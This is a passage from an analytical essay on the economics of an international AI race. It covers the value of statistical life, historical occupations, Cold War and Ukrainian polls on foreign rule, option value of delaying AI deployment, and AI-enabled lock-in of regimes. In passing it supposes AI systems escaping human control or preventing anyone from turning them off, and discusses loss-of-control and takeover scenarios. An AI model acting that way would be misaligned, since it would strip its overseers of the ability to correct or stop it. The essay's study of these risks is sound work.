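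On these figures, one American death counts as much as 37 deaths in low-income countries. The gap reflects what people can afford and doesn't mean poorer people care less about staying alive. If VSL is the same multiple of income everywhere, people in every country would give up the same share of their income for a given small cut in risk. That share seems a better guide to a danger that threatens everyone than a worldwide total in dollars, which would mostly reflect the preferences of rich countries.

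The relationship between VSL and income, which Kaplow used as evidence against a high γ, also affects how much danger wealth can offset. In Jones's formula, a 1% rise in consumption raises the value of life by (γ + 1/6)%. Kearsley assumes that VSL rises in proportion to income, as do Pega and colleagues, which implies a γ of about 0.83. At that value, a large enough gain could compensate for any risk short of certain death.

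Hammitt cites studies of how VSL changed over time that suggest the opposite. For each 1% rise in income, VSL rose by 1.5% to 2% in the United States between 1940 and 1980, and by 3% in the Chinese city of Chengdu between 2005 and 2016. Under Jones's formula, no amount of wealth could compensate for a risk above 33% if VSL rises by 1.5% for each 1% rise in income, above 17% if it rises by 2%, or above 8% if it rises by 3%. These limits are rough, because other changes over those years may explain part of the rise in VSL.

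### Whether people pay more to avoid many deaths at once

Standard VSL calculations treat 1,000 separate deaths and a single disaster that kills 1,000 people as equally bad. Hammitt thinks people plausibly have a higher VSL for catastrophic and dreaded risks, but he finds only weak evidence on how much higher. The OECD finds that the type of risk makes no significant difference, except perhaps for cancer. Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher VSL for deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic, but their reason is that these would be unpleasant ways to die, not that many people would die together.

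Public spending, if anything, suggests the opposite. The economist Joshua Gans reports that Judy Chevalier inferred a value of only about $750,000 per life from what society spends on protection against asteroids, less than a tenth of the usual figure. People may care less about remote disasters, or governments may neglect dangers that have not yet killed anyone.

Data on wages and purchases mainly show how people value their own safety, so they can't settle whether deaths should count for more when they happen together. The EPA notes that many people will pay more for a measure that also protects others. That is a reason to put a higher price on extinction, which would kill a person's family and friends as well, but people care about the deaths of others whether or not they happen together. An analyst who multiplies the cost of a catastrophe because everyone dies at once is making an ethical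 judgment that the evidence on VSL neither supports nor rules out.

### Losses that VSL leaves out

VSL mainly reflects the preferences of current workers. *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* points out that today's markets don't capture the preferences of children, the unborn and future generations. Jones calculates that counting even one future generation, as large as the present one, would triple the value at stake. Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out future people. They argue that a government that gave overwhelming weight to the existence of future generations would impose extreme burdens on people today for tiny cuts in risk, and that voters would not accept this. Their approach is more likely to win public support, but it underprices extinction for anyone who thinks later generations matter.

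A calculation based on VSL puts the cost of a safe loss, in which a rival takes control of a country without killing anyone, at zero. The OECD advises governments to value pain and suffering separately from death, but Pega and colleagues note that there are few studies of what people would pay to avoid non-fatal harm. Those studies concern disease and injury, so they would be a weak basis for pricing the loss of political freedom.

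Leaving out subjugation can reverse a decision. In the earlier example based on Katzke and Futerman's argument, counting only deaths strongly favours holding back, which cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2%. But holding back also brings an 18% risk of subordination, and if citizens consider that half as bad as death, racing is slightly better.

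## How bad life would be under a rival's AI-enabled dominance

Subordination could be half as bad as death or hardly a loss at all, depending on what the winner does with its power. A safe loss guarantees only that the winner's AI stays under control. The losing country might become a prosperous runner-up, or the winner might kill everyone in it.

### From second place to extermination

| Outcome for the losing country | What the winner gains | What might restrain the winner |
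|---|---|---|
| Lower rank, rising living standards | Prestige and the first claim on new resources | Little needs restraining, since the losers also get richer |
| Economic dependence | High prices for its AI and the power to cut off access | Competing suppliers and the need for paying customers |
| Political subordination | A compliant government that won't build a rival AI | Resistance and the cost of enforcing orders |
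| Totalitarian rule | Protection against revolt | Soldiers, police and informers who may refuse to obey |
| Extermination | Land, resources and the end of a possible threat | Retaliation, conscience and the value of the losers' work |

AI weakens many of the restraints on how a winner treats the losers. A winner whose machines do all the work doesn't need the losers as workers or customers. If AI can search every message, recognise every face and operate armed drones, a few officials could enforce orders without the huge police force this once required. Anthropic gave this as a reason to fear authoritarian governments, but it applies to any government that controls such a system.

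Abundance has the opposite effect because a rich winner gives up little by being generous. If AI multiplied world output a thousandfold, the winner could give everyone else as much as the whole world produces today and lose only 0.1% of the new total. It would have little reason to plunder them. But it might still fear that a former enemy would build its own AI, and that fear would give it a motive for political control or worse. Abundance therefore reduces the danger of plunder more than the danger of domination.

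### What conquerors have taken

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He concludes that ruthless invaders can profit from industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing the defeated to collaborate, whereas many scholars had thought that nationalism made modern countries unprofitable to exploit. He argues that development makes exploitation easier, because it gives the occupier more ways to pressure people and gives people stronger reasons to cooperate.

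France's payments to Nazi Germany between 1940 and 1944 were among the largest recorded international transfers. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* estimates that they required a 16% cut in consumption for twenty years. Forced labour and controls on wages and prices added substantially to the burden. In Jones's model, a 16% cut in consumption lowers the value of each year by only about 3%, whether γ is 1 or 2.

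By that measure, even exceptional plunder is a small loss compared with death. But lost consumption was only a small part of what made the occupation terrible. German and Vichy authorities deported about 75,000 Jews from France, and very few survived. The same conqueror can exploit most of a population economically and exterminate a minority, so people need to consider how a winner would treat their group as well as the average citizen.

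The odds of the worst outcomes matter much more than the size of the plunder. Suppose that life under economic dependence is worth 97% as much as a free life, life under political subordination is worth half as much, and extermination is worth nothing. If a citizen thinks the chances of these outcomes after a defeat are 70%, 20% and 10%, losing is worth 78% of a free life. If the chances are instead 40%, 20% and 40%, losing is worth 49%. In the earlier example based on Aarne and Petrie's model, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, a bloc would then need a 62% chance of winning before it broke an agreement, up from 46%.

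Past occupations are an imperfect guide to those odds. Wartime Germany was short of food, fuel and workers, so it had stronger reasons to plunder than a winner with abundant AI would have. But it also needed French officials to govern and French workers to produce, which gave many people some protection and let part of the old elite keep their positions by collaborating. A winner with capable enough AI would not need those officials or workers.

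### Cold War polls on nuclear war and communist rule

During the Cold War, pollsters asked people whether they would rather risk death or live under a rival. *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibit on American civil defence, cites a poll from the Berlin crisis of 1961 in which 82% of Americans preferred nuclear war to communism. The British were much less willing to fight. When Gallup asked Britons whether they would "rather be Red than dead", according to Time, 31% chose communism, 21% chose nuclear war and 48% refused to answer. Time called the question loaded, and the many refusals suggest that many people found the choice unacceptable or unreal.

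People who preferred nuclear war didn't necessarily prefer extinction. A few months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Gallup asked Americans about their own chances of surviving an all-out nuclear war. Only 5% thought their chances were very good, while 37% thought they were about even and 52% poor. But according to Gizmodo, most Americans at the time believed the country could rebuild afterward.

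We can use these expectations to estimate roughly how bad people thought communist rule would be. Someone who expects a 50% chance of surviving a war, and still prefers it, must value life under communism less than half as much as life after the war. Someone who expects a 10% chance must value it less than a tenth as much. This assumes that people meant their answers literally. Some may have wanted to show resolve, hoping that a willingness to fight would prevent both war and surrender.

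Later polls suggest that people can dislike a rival's system more while becoming less willing to risk everything to avoid it. Smith reports in *The Polls* that the share of Americans who considered communism the worst kind of government rose from 44% in 1973 to 61% in 1982. Yet by 1984, according to *Public mood*, Americans believed they could neither win nor survive a nuclear exchange and seemed ready for more far-reaching arms control.

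Few people wanted to submit to the Soviet Union when they had milder options. Voorhoeve's *Pacifist-Neutralism in Western Europe* cites a March 1981 survey that asked people in five countries how their country could best provide for its security. Only 2% to 7% chose greater accommodation to Soviet interests. Neutrality was more popular, with 14% to 20% support in Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, and 40% in France. A country that falls behind in AI might also have options between fighting the leader and obeying it.

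### What Ukrainians would risk to avoid Russian rule

Ukrainians have faced a real threat of conquest, so their survey answers are probably better evidence than those of people imagining one. *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026) reports a survey of 2,580 people in December 2024 and January 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of strategies for the war that differed in deaths, the risk of a Russian nuclear strike, lost territory and Ukraine's political future. Half considered the next three months, and the rest considered a full year, over which a strategy could involve up to 160,000 military deaths, 24,000 civilian deaths and a 45% risk of a nuclear strike.

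Both groups categorically rejected a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv, and the much higher costs in the second version made little difference. Respondents were more willing to accept neutrality or lost territory than those in a similar survey in July 2022. In that survey, 79% opposed every option that would lead to a Russian-controlled government, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

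The two surveys are strong evidence that people may consider foreign political control far worse than neutrality or losing territory, but much weaker evidence that they consider it worse than death. The highest death toll in the survey was well under 1% of Ukraine's population, and even a nuclear strike would probably leave most Ukrainians alive. A person who would accept that much danger to avoid Russian rule might still prefer Russian rule to certain death, or to a 15% risk of extinction.

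Most Ukrainians would also refuse to give up freedom for wealth, a trade that a generous but controlling AI winner might offer. CEPA reports that 30% of Ukrainians in 2017 and 24% in 2023 preferred a country with limited freedom and high prosperity to one with guaranteed freedoms and possibly lower prosperity. The question didn't include foreign rule, which would presumably have made the offer even less attractive, or the enormous wealth that AI might bring, which might have made it more attractive.

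### American fears of a Chinese lead

Pollsters have recently asked Americans about leadership in AI instead of subjugation. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 38% of respondents rated their concern about China becoming the world leader in AI at 10 out of 10. People who knew more about AI were neither more nor less worried. RAND concludes that the concern comes from broader attitudes to competition with China, so the poll is weak evidence of what people expect Chinese AI to do to them.

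Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for their country to lead in AI, while 22% considered it not too important or not at all important. Among people aged 65 or over, 56% considered it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters, most of whom preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result. They probably would not have chosen this if they thought a Chinese lead meant subjugation. But in a 2025 survey by the same firm, most voters wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down.

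### Whose victory would be worse

The usual argument for an American victory is that a dictatorship would use superintelligence to rule as it already does, but with fewer limits. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which supports both safety rules and an American lead, argues that anyone who appreciates the potential of superintelligence should be reluctant to let dictators have it. China's government already censors its citizens and faces no competitive elections, and people in a defeated country would probably have even less influence over it than Chinese citizens do.

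Some people who worry about losing control of AI argue that the Chinese Communist Party would see an AI it couldn't control as a threat to its power. The party also supervises companies closely, so it might stop a dangerous project sooner than American officials would.

This argument supports a Chinese victory only if it would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose an American values a safe American victory at 1 and catastrophe at 0. If Chinese control lowered the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 10%, they should prefer a Chinese victory only if life after a safe one would be worth at least 94% as much as life after a safe American one. If it lowered the risk from 50% to 20%, the required value would be about 63%. A determination to control everything might prevent a catastrophe, but it could also make life after a safe Chinese victory worse.

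A controlling government also might not notice the danger in time. Officials who fear punishment for bad news may hide it, as Soviet officials did before and after the Chernobyl disaster. A Chinese engineer who found a serious problem could report it to superiors but would take a large personal risk by telling the public. An American engineer has more freedom to go public, although the US government might still react too late.

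An American victory might not protect freedom either. Katzke and Futerman warned that the few people in charge of a superintelligence could overthrow their own government. Elections and courts restrain a president partly because officials and soldiers can refuse unlawful orders. If obedient AI replaced those people, whoever controlled the AI would hold power. Democratic institutions still give the United States a better starting point, but they were designed for a government that depends on human cooperation.

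Beijing has its own reasons to fear losing. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China as determined never to depend on an outside power for its industry, because of its memories of a "century of humiliations". Chinese leaders who remember such dependence as the start of a humiliation would probably consider reliance on foreign AI much worse than an American economist would, who might see it as a mild loss if incomes kept rising.

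People in other countries disagree about whether they would rather deal with the United States or China. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) draws on interviews with 42,151 people in 36 countries. China was more popular than the United States in 25 of them, and more people trusted Xi than Trump in 22. India, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea were among the few countries that preferred the United States.

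Overall, more people think the US government respects its citizens' freedoms than think China's does, though in Sweden the share who think so of the United States fell from 61% in 2021 to 27% in 2026. But in 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75% said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs a great deal or a fair amount, compared with 45% for China. For someone outside both countries, how much the winner of an AI race interferes abroad may matter more than how it treats its own citizens.

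These opinions are a weak guide to which country people would want to dominate the world, partly because they can change quickly. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Canadians who viewed the United States favourably fell from 57% to 33%, while the share who viewed China favourably rose from 14% to 44%. The Council on Foreign Relations links the worldwide shift partly to American tariffs, aid cuts and use of force, policies that a future president could reverse. Trust in AI also follows a different pattern. In a Public First poll covered by The Next Web, people trusted AI from their own country most, followed by AI from Japan and then the United States. Many people would probably prefer that neither superpower won.

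### Whether a lead would bring dominance

The worst forms of safe loss can happen only if the winner can overpower its rival. Being first to build a better AI may not give a country that much power, though Trump assumes it will when he claims that "whoever wins AI wins."

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which amounted to a lead of one or two years. It described China's strategy as "fast follow". China would accept a modest lag in AI models for about ten years while it learned to make better chips. Meanwhile, it would put AI to work faster in factories, robots and weapons, where it expected an advantage. A country with slightly worse AI but far more factories could be the stronger of the two.

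According to the essay, this strategy would fail if American AI became superintelligent while Chinese AI was still approaching that level, because a lead in robots and drones would then matter little. The disagreement is therefore largely about how suddenly AI will improve. Even a large lead in AI would not let the winner dictate terms to a nuclear power unless its AI could also prevent nuclear retaliation. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they could face domination even if the United States and China could not dominate each other.

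Doubt that a lead would bring dominance makes restraint more attractive. Suppose a lead has a 30% chance of leaving the loser with nothing, and the loser otherwise keeps 90% of what the winner has. The winner's advantage, W, then averages 0.37 instead of 1. In the earlier example of equal rivals based on Roussel and colleagues' model, the harm from catastrophe that would justify pausing while the rival races falls from 7.5 to about 2.1. If the rival also pauses, a state should pause even if catastrophe is no worse than losing everything.

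### What leaders and ordinary people would lose

Leaders have more to lose from a mild defeat than their citizens do. A president who becomes subordinate to a foreign government loses most of the office's power, and the owners of a defeated AI company may lose their fortunes. A nurse or a farmer might keep the same job, or might live better without one if the winner shared its wealth. But under totalitarian rule or extermination, ordinary people would lose as much as anyone.

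Victory may also be worth less to ordinary people than to their leaders. If a small group controlled the winning AI, most citizens of the winning country could have little more power than the people of the defeated one. Both differences make W smaller for citizens than for leaders. If leaders expect to lose everything in any defeat, and citizens face the odds in the last example, a catastrophe cost of 5 would be enough to make citizens, but not leaders, want a pause while the rival races.

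However, leaders can't assume that ordinary people care only about their living standards. The Ukrainians who rejected a Russian-controlled government were mostly not politicians or company owners, and many had already suffered from the war. They were more willing to compromise on territory than on who would govern them. Citizens as well as leaders might therefore reject a settlement that offered the losing side wealth but no political independence.

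## What permanence adds to the cost of losing and to the value of waiting

The German occupation of France lasted four years, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe lasted about 45. A country that lost an AI race might stay subordinate for much longer, and extinction would be permanent. When a choice could do permanent harm, decision-makers who expect to learn more have a reason to wait, because they couldn't undo a mistake later. In a race, though, waiting could also lead to a permanent loss.

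### Learning before an irreversible choice

Economists first analysed this problem for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness whose future value nobody yet knows. Developing it is irreversible, while preserving it for now leaves both options open until people know more. This chance to learn makes preservation more valuable, and they called the extra value quasi-option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied plans to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often.

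The same reasoning applies to a state that has built a powerful AI. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of being safe. Deploying it yields 100 if it is safe and costs 200 if it isn't, so deploying now is worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve. But suppose that waiting one period would reveal whether the AI is safe, and would cost 5 if the state then deployed it. The state would deploy a safe AI for a gain of 95 and shelve an unsafe one for nothing, so waiting is worth

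0.7 × 95 = 66.5.

Almost all of this value comes from learning. A state that waited and learned nothing would face the same gamble, worth 10, minus the 5 lost to the delay, which leaves 5. The quasi-option value is the difference between 66.5 and 5, or 61.5.

Even a weak test can make waiting worthwhile. If the test never rejects a safe AI, waiting is better than deploying now as long as the test catches more than about 8% of unsafe ones. A state that doubts its safety tests therefore still has a reason to run them, provided it would shelve an AI that failed.

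Measured quasi-option values vary a lot. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, where the chance to learn justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what respondents would pay for the improvements. The value in the AI example is large because the two possible outcomes are very different and one test can distinguish between them.

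### Options on investments

Financial economists developed a similar idea for companies. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) observed that most investments are largely irreversible but that companies can delay them until they have new information. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built on this in a 1994 book, which compares an investment opportunity to a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. A company that invests uses up its option, so it should count the lost option as part of the cost.

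Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that this option value and quasi-option value are equivalent, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they differ. Quasi-option value measures what learning adds for someone who waits. Dixit and Pindyck's value measures how much better off a decision-maker is with the option to wait and learn than with a choice between now and never. In the AI example, Dixit and Pindyck's value is 66.5 − 10 = 56.5, and quasi-option value is 61.5. They differ by 5 because a state that could learn nothing would deploy immediately and avoid the loss from delay.

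Traeger's rule is to act now only if the immediate net benefit exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to act later without learning. Here the net benefit is 10 and the sum is 66.5 (61.5 plus 5), so the state should wait. Both definitions give the same advice when applied correctly. Comparing 10 with the quasi-option value alone would also give the right answer here, but in a closer case a state that did this might deploy too soon.

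### Why waiting does not depend on risk aversion

None of these calculations uses concave utility. Fisher's derivation shows why. A decision-maker who learns first can choose the better option in each case, and the expected result is the average of the best outcomes. One who can't learn must choose a single option for every case, and gets the best of the average outcomes. The first can never be smaller than the second:

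average of the best outcomes ≥ best of the average outcomes.

This follows because taking a maximum is a convex operation, whatever the shape of the utility function. It therefore holds even when payoffs are measured in dollars, so a risk-neutral state has the same reason to wait.

Risk aversion usually strengthens the reason to wait. If a risk-averse state counts the loss of 200 as if it were 300, deploying now is worth −20, while waiting for a perfect test is still worth 66.5. The advantage of waiting rises from 56.5 to 86.5.

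Concave utility can also weaken the case for waiting. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the usual argument for keeping options open can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In the standard CRRA model, a high γ means both strong risk aversion and strong reluctance to shift consumption over time. A poor country that badly needed AI's benefits now might therefore be highly risk-averse and still be unwilling to accept a long delay.

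### When a faster technology deserves a slower start

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend the argument from one decision to the gradual adoption of AI across an economy. In their model, a risk-neutral planner can switch each sector from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back, and each of those will suffer damage proportional to the technology's power.

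The planner learns from the passage of time. If a disaster is coming, it has a constant chance of striking each year, so every quiet year makes it less likely that one is coming at all. The planner should adopt the technology in a sector once

extra output now > μ × λ × η × discounted loss from a disaster.

Here μ (mu) is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ (lambda) is its yearly rate of arrival if it is coming, and η (eta) is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss includes the lasting damage and the output the old technology would have produced. The least vulnerable sectors should adopt the new technology first.

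In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors that use the technology would be stuck with it. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

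Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Faster growth also makes the possible disaster grow faster. It also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a delay of a few years gives up a smaller part of the total. But when the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

This is a useful reply to anyone who treats the size of the potential gains as a reason to hurry, but we can learn little about superintelligence from the figures of 40 and 60 years. The model works only if growth stays below the discount rate of 4%, and the best level of adoption falls to zero as growth approaches that rate. The 3.8% case is very close to the limit, and the model would not work with Jones's assumption of 10% growth at the same discount rate.

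The way the planner learns is a bigger problem. Years without a disaster are reassuring only if a disaster could already have happened. If AI can escape human control only above some level of capability, decades of safe experience below that level are weak evidence about what happens above it. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that using the technology doesn't speed up learning, though they acknowledge that limited early adoption could be valuable as an experiment.

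Private companies adopt AI too early in this model because they count only part of the damage. One remedy is to let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make the most dangerous ones wait. Gans (2024) suggests making AI adoption easier to reverse, which would make mistakes less harmful without requiring as much delay. That could work for AI in schools or offices, but it would do little for an AI that could prevent anyone from turning it off.

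### When a rival may deploy first

The state in the first example could wait without losing its chance to deploy. In a race, a rival might use the delay to deploy its own AI. Suppose the rival does so with probability q, and that both AIs are safe or neither is. If they are safe, the state suffers a safe loss worth −50. If they aren't, it suffers the same loss of 200 as if it had deployed its own. Being overtaken is then worth

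0.7 × (−50) + 0.3 × (−200) = −95,

and waiting is worth

(1 − q) × 66.5 − q × 95.

Waiting is better than deploying now unless the state thinks q, the chance that the rival goes first during the delay, is more than about 35%. The threat of pre-emption reduces the value of waiting, as in Tan's model, but a moderate threat doesn't eliminate it.

The threshold also depends on what the rival does with the test results. If the state shares them and the rival deploys only a safe AI, being overtaken still means a safe loss but no longer a catastrophe, so the threshold rises from 35% to about 56%. Sharing safety findings can therefore help even a selfish state, as long as the findings don't also help the rival build its AI faster.

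### Whether AI could make a defeat permanent

The figure of −50 could represent a few bad decades or a permanent defeat. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could let institutions last almost indefinitely. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

Suppose one power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It could train an AI to enforce that constitution and put it in charge of the machines that serve as soldiers and police. It could store copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident or attack would destroy them all. As the working AIs learned and changed, the original could check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US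 Constitution.

AI could remove other causes of political change. Regimes often change when their leaders die, but a digital copy of a leader would not age. Later generations often reject their parents' values, but rulers could design AI citizens to support the regime. A regime wouldn't need all these powers at once. MacAskill suggests that a government secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another 20, and then another 40.

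No political order has lasted forever. MacAskill answers this objection by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison shows that past change doesn't rule out future stability, but it doesn't show that stability is near. A reader of the summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, objected that several AI institutions with conflicting values would keep competing and evolving. MacAskill's longer paper partly answers this. One power might defeat all the others, or defence might become so much easier than attack that borders stopped moving, though neither is certain.

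Holden Karnofsky made lock-in part of his case that this could be the most important century in history, but he also named it as one of the argument's weakest points. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it relied on some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied a much fuller argument. But that argument still depends on people being able to fix an AI's goals and check them over very long periods, which is harder than keeping an AI under control for the first few years after a victory. A safe loss could therefore still turn into a loss of control much later.

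How much worse a defeat is for being permanent depends on how much people care about the distant future. If they discount future harm at 3% a year, a permanent defeat is about 1.4 times as bad as an equally harsh one that ends after 40 years. At 1% a year, it is about three times as bad. With no discounting, the total harm from a permanent defeat has no limit.

Permanence can also change the value of the other outcomes. The state should stop waiting if the probability that the rival will deploy first reaches the threshold shown in the table.

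| Change to the example | Threshold for deploying now |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Safe loss is three times as bad | 24% |
| Catastrophe is three times as bad | 63% |
| Safe loss and catastrophe are both three times as bad | 50% |
| Victory is also three times as good | 36% |

A state that counted only defeat as permanent would race too readily. Human extinction is also permanent, and counting that strengthens the case for waiting unless permanence raises the value of victory just as much. MacAskill questions whether extinction is uniquely permanent. He thinks another species or an alien civilisation might eventually take humanity's place, which could reduce the value of preventing extinction by perhaps 75%. That reduction matters to someone who values civilisation of any kind, but not to a government whose concern is its own citizens.

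Winning could also make a mistake permanent. If a few leaders controlled the winning AI and used it to lock in their values, their own citizens would lose the chance to correct those values. For those citizens, winning later with better safeguards might be worth more than winning now.

### Settlements that cannot be undone

A settlement can also give up options. In the example, a permanent ban on deployment is worth 0, less than the 10 from deploying now. If the rival also complies, a ban that ends when tests show the AI is safe is worth 66.5. The state therefore gains from restraint in this case only if the ban can be ended.

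The technology that could make a dictatorship permanent could also enforce a treaty. MacAskill describes two countries that build a treaty's terms into all their military and law-enforcement AIs, after each has verified the other's systems. Such a treaty could reassure a state that fears betrayal, but it could lock in a badly drafted rule or a division of resources that later generations considered unjust. If either side could leave at will, though, each would fear that the other was about to leave. It seems better to make a settlement very hard for one side to break but possible for both to revise together.

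How to share the gains is one matter the parties may want to settle before they learn more. Sharing can work as insurance while nobody knows who will win, as Bostrom and colleagues argued. Once the likely winner is clear, it has much less reason to share. If two equal, risk-averse states wait to find out who is ahead, they may lose the chance to insure each other. They could avoid this by agreeing on shares early and leaving the date of deployment open until they know whether the AI is safe.

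### The danger of lingering

Waiting also means spending longer in a world that may already be dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a model in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the current level of technology. The total risk is then each level's yearly risk multiplied by the years spent there, added up across all levels. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level and so halves the risk there, even if the next level is more dangerous.

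In this model, stopping technological progress forever makes catastrophe inevitable, because any constant yearly risk eventually leads to one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returned the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower for a while, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. It could survive in the long term only by reaching a level of technology at which the risk keeps falling towards zero.

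They then explain why it might fall. As in Jones's work, richer people care more about survival relative to consumption, so they sacrifice more for safety. In their main model, the total risk stays below 100% only if γ is greater than 1. With γ at 1.5 and a current risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

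That is a small benefit compared with the possible danger of the leap itself. If AI produced the leap and added more than about a 1.1% risk of catastrophe, humanity's chance of survival would fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their conclusion may not hold when the risk comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it. Gan's model includes both kinds of danger.

Their first model also speeds up everything that affects safety by the same amount. In their counterexample, safety improves on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, so faster progress can turn a good chance of survival into certain catastrophe. An AI race is closer to this counterexample if companies can buy more computing power but safety researchers still need time to understand the results.

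We can add lingering to the earlier example by leaving out the rival and supposing that, during the wait, the state suffers another catastrophe that costs it 200 and that deploying a safe AI would have prevented. Even on the generous assumption that deploying now would remove this danger completely, waiting is better unless the chance of a catastrophe during the delay exceeds about 21%. If the risk is 0.1% a year, a ten-year wait lowers the value of waiting only from 66.5 to about 64, but if it is 2% a month, even a one-year wait is too long.

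The background risk is therefore a weak reason to hurry today if it is around 0.1% a year, but it could become a strong one if companies paused while running AIs already close to escaping control. Pausing earlier would avoid much of that danger, but researchers might learn less from the pause, since Bostrom assumes in his timing model that safety work goes fastest once they have the nearly finished system to study.

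## Whether rules for repeated betting apply to a single decisive race

A gambler who plans to keep playing has a reason for caution that someone making a single bet lacks, because money lost today can't be staked tomorrow. The best-known rule for such a gambler is the Kelly criterion, under which the gambler never stakes everything on a bet that can be lost. Some writers on AI think civilisation should follow the same rule. If they are right, there is a case against risking extinction that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk.

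### How Kelly found the best stake

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets baseball results over a private wire before others do. The teams are evenly matched and bets pay even money, but the wire is noisy, so some of the tips are wrong.

Suppose a tip is right with probability p, and the gambler stakes a fraction f of his capital on every game. A win multiplies his capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, he has

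starting capital × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

Over a long series, the share of wins settles close to p. The growth of his capital per bet, measured in logarithms, therefore approaches

G = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

Raising the stake slightly adds p/(1 + f) to this growth through the wins and takes away (1 − p)/(1 − f) through the losses. Growth is highest when the two are equal, which happens at

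f = 2p − 1.

If the gambler wins 60% of the time, he should stake 20% of his capital, a result that *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* also uses as an example. His capital then grows by about 2% a bet.

Staking everything raises expected capital by 20% per bet, compared with 4% for the Kelly stake. After ten bets, the all-in gambler has on average 6.2 times his starting capital, and the Kelly gambler has 1.5 times. But the all-in gambler has a 99.4% chance of being broke by then, and his average comes entirely from the 0.6% chance that he wins all ten bets and holds 1,024 times his starting capital.

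The same method works for other odds. If a bet wins with probability p and pays b times the stake, the best fraction to stake is p − (1 − p)/b, which never exceeds p, however large the prize. For a bet with the 15% risk of catastrophe in Roussel and colleagues' model, the limit would be 85%. Even a stake that large would require keeping at least 15% of civilisation somewhere that a runaway AI could not reach.

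### What Kelly assumed

Kelly's claim was about a game that never ends. In that game, a gambler who uses the Kelly fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stay ahead. Kelly accepted that if the game stopped after a fixed number of bets, the best stake would depend on how the gambler valued being broke compared with having a fortune.

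The gambler must also be able to reinvest his winnings and choose the size of his stake. Kelly gave the example of a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar each week on the bet with the highest expected return. His wins and losses add up instead of multiplying, so one bad week doesn't shrink his later bets.

A bet that is worth taking with part of one's wealth can ruin someone who has to expose all of it. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) uses the example of a coin toss in which heads raises a player's wealth by 50% and tails lowers it by 40%. Average wealth rises by 5% a toss, but one head and one tail together leave the player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what he had. After 100 tosses, average wealth is 131 times the starting amount, while a player with the typical 50 heads has about half a percent of his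 starting wealth left. If he could expose only a quarter of his wealth to each toss, it would typically grow by 0.6% a toss.

### Civilisation as a gambler

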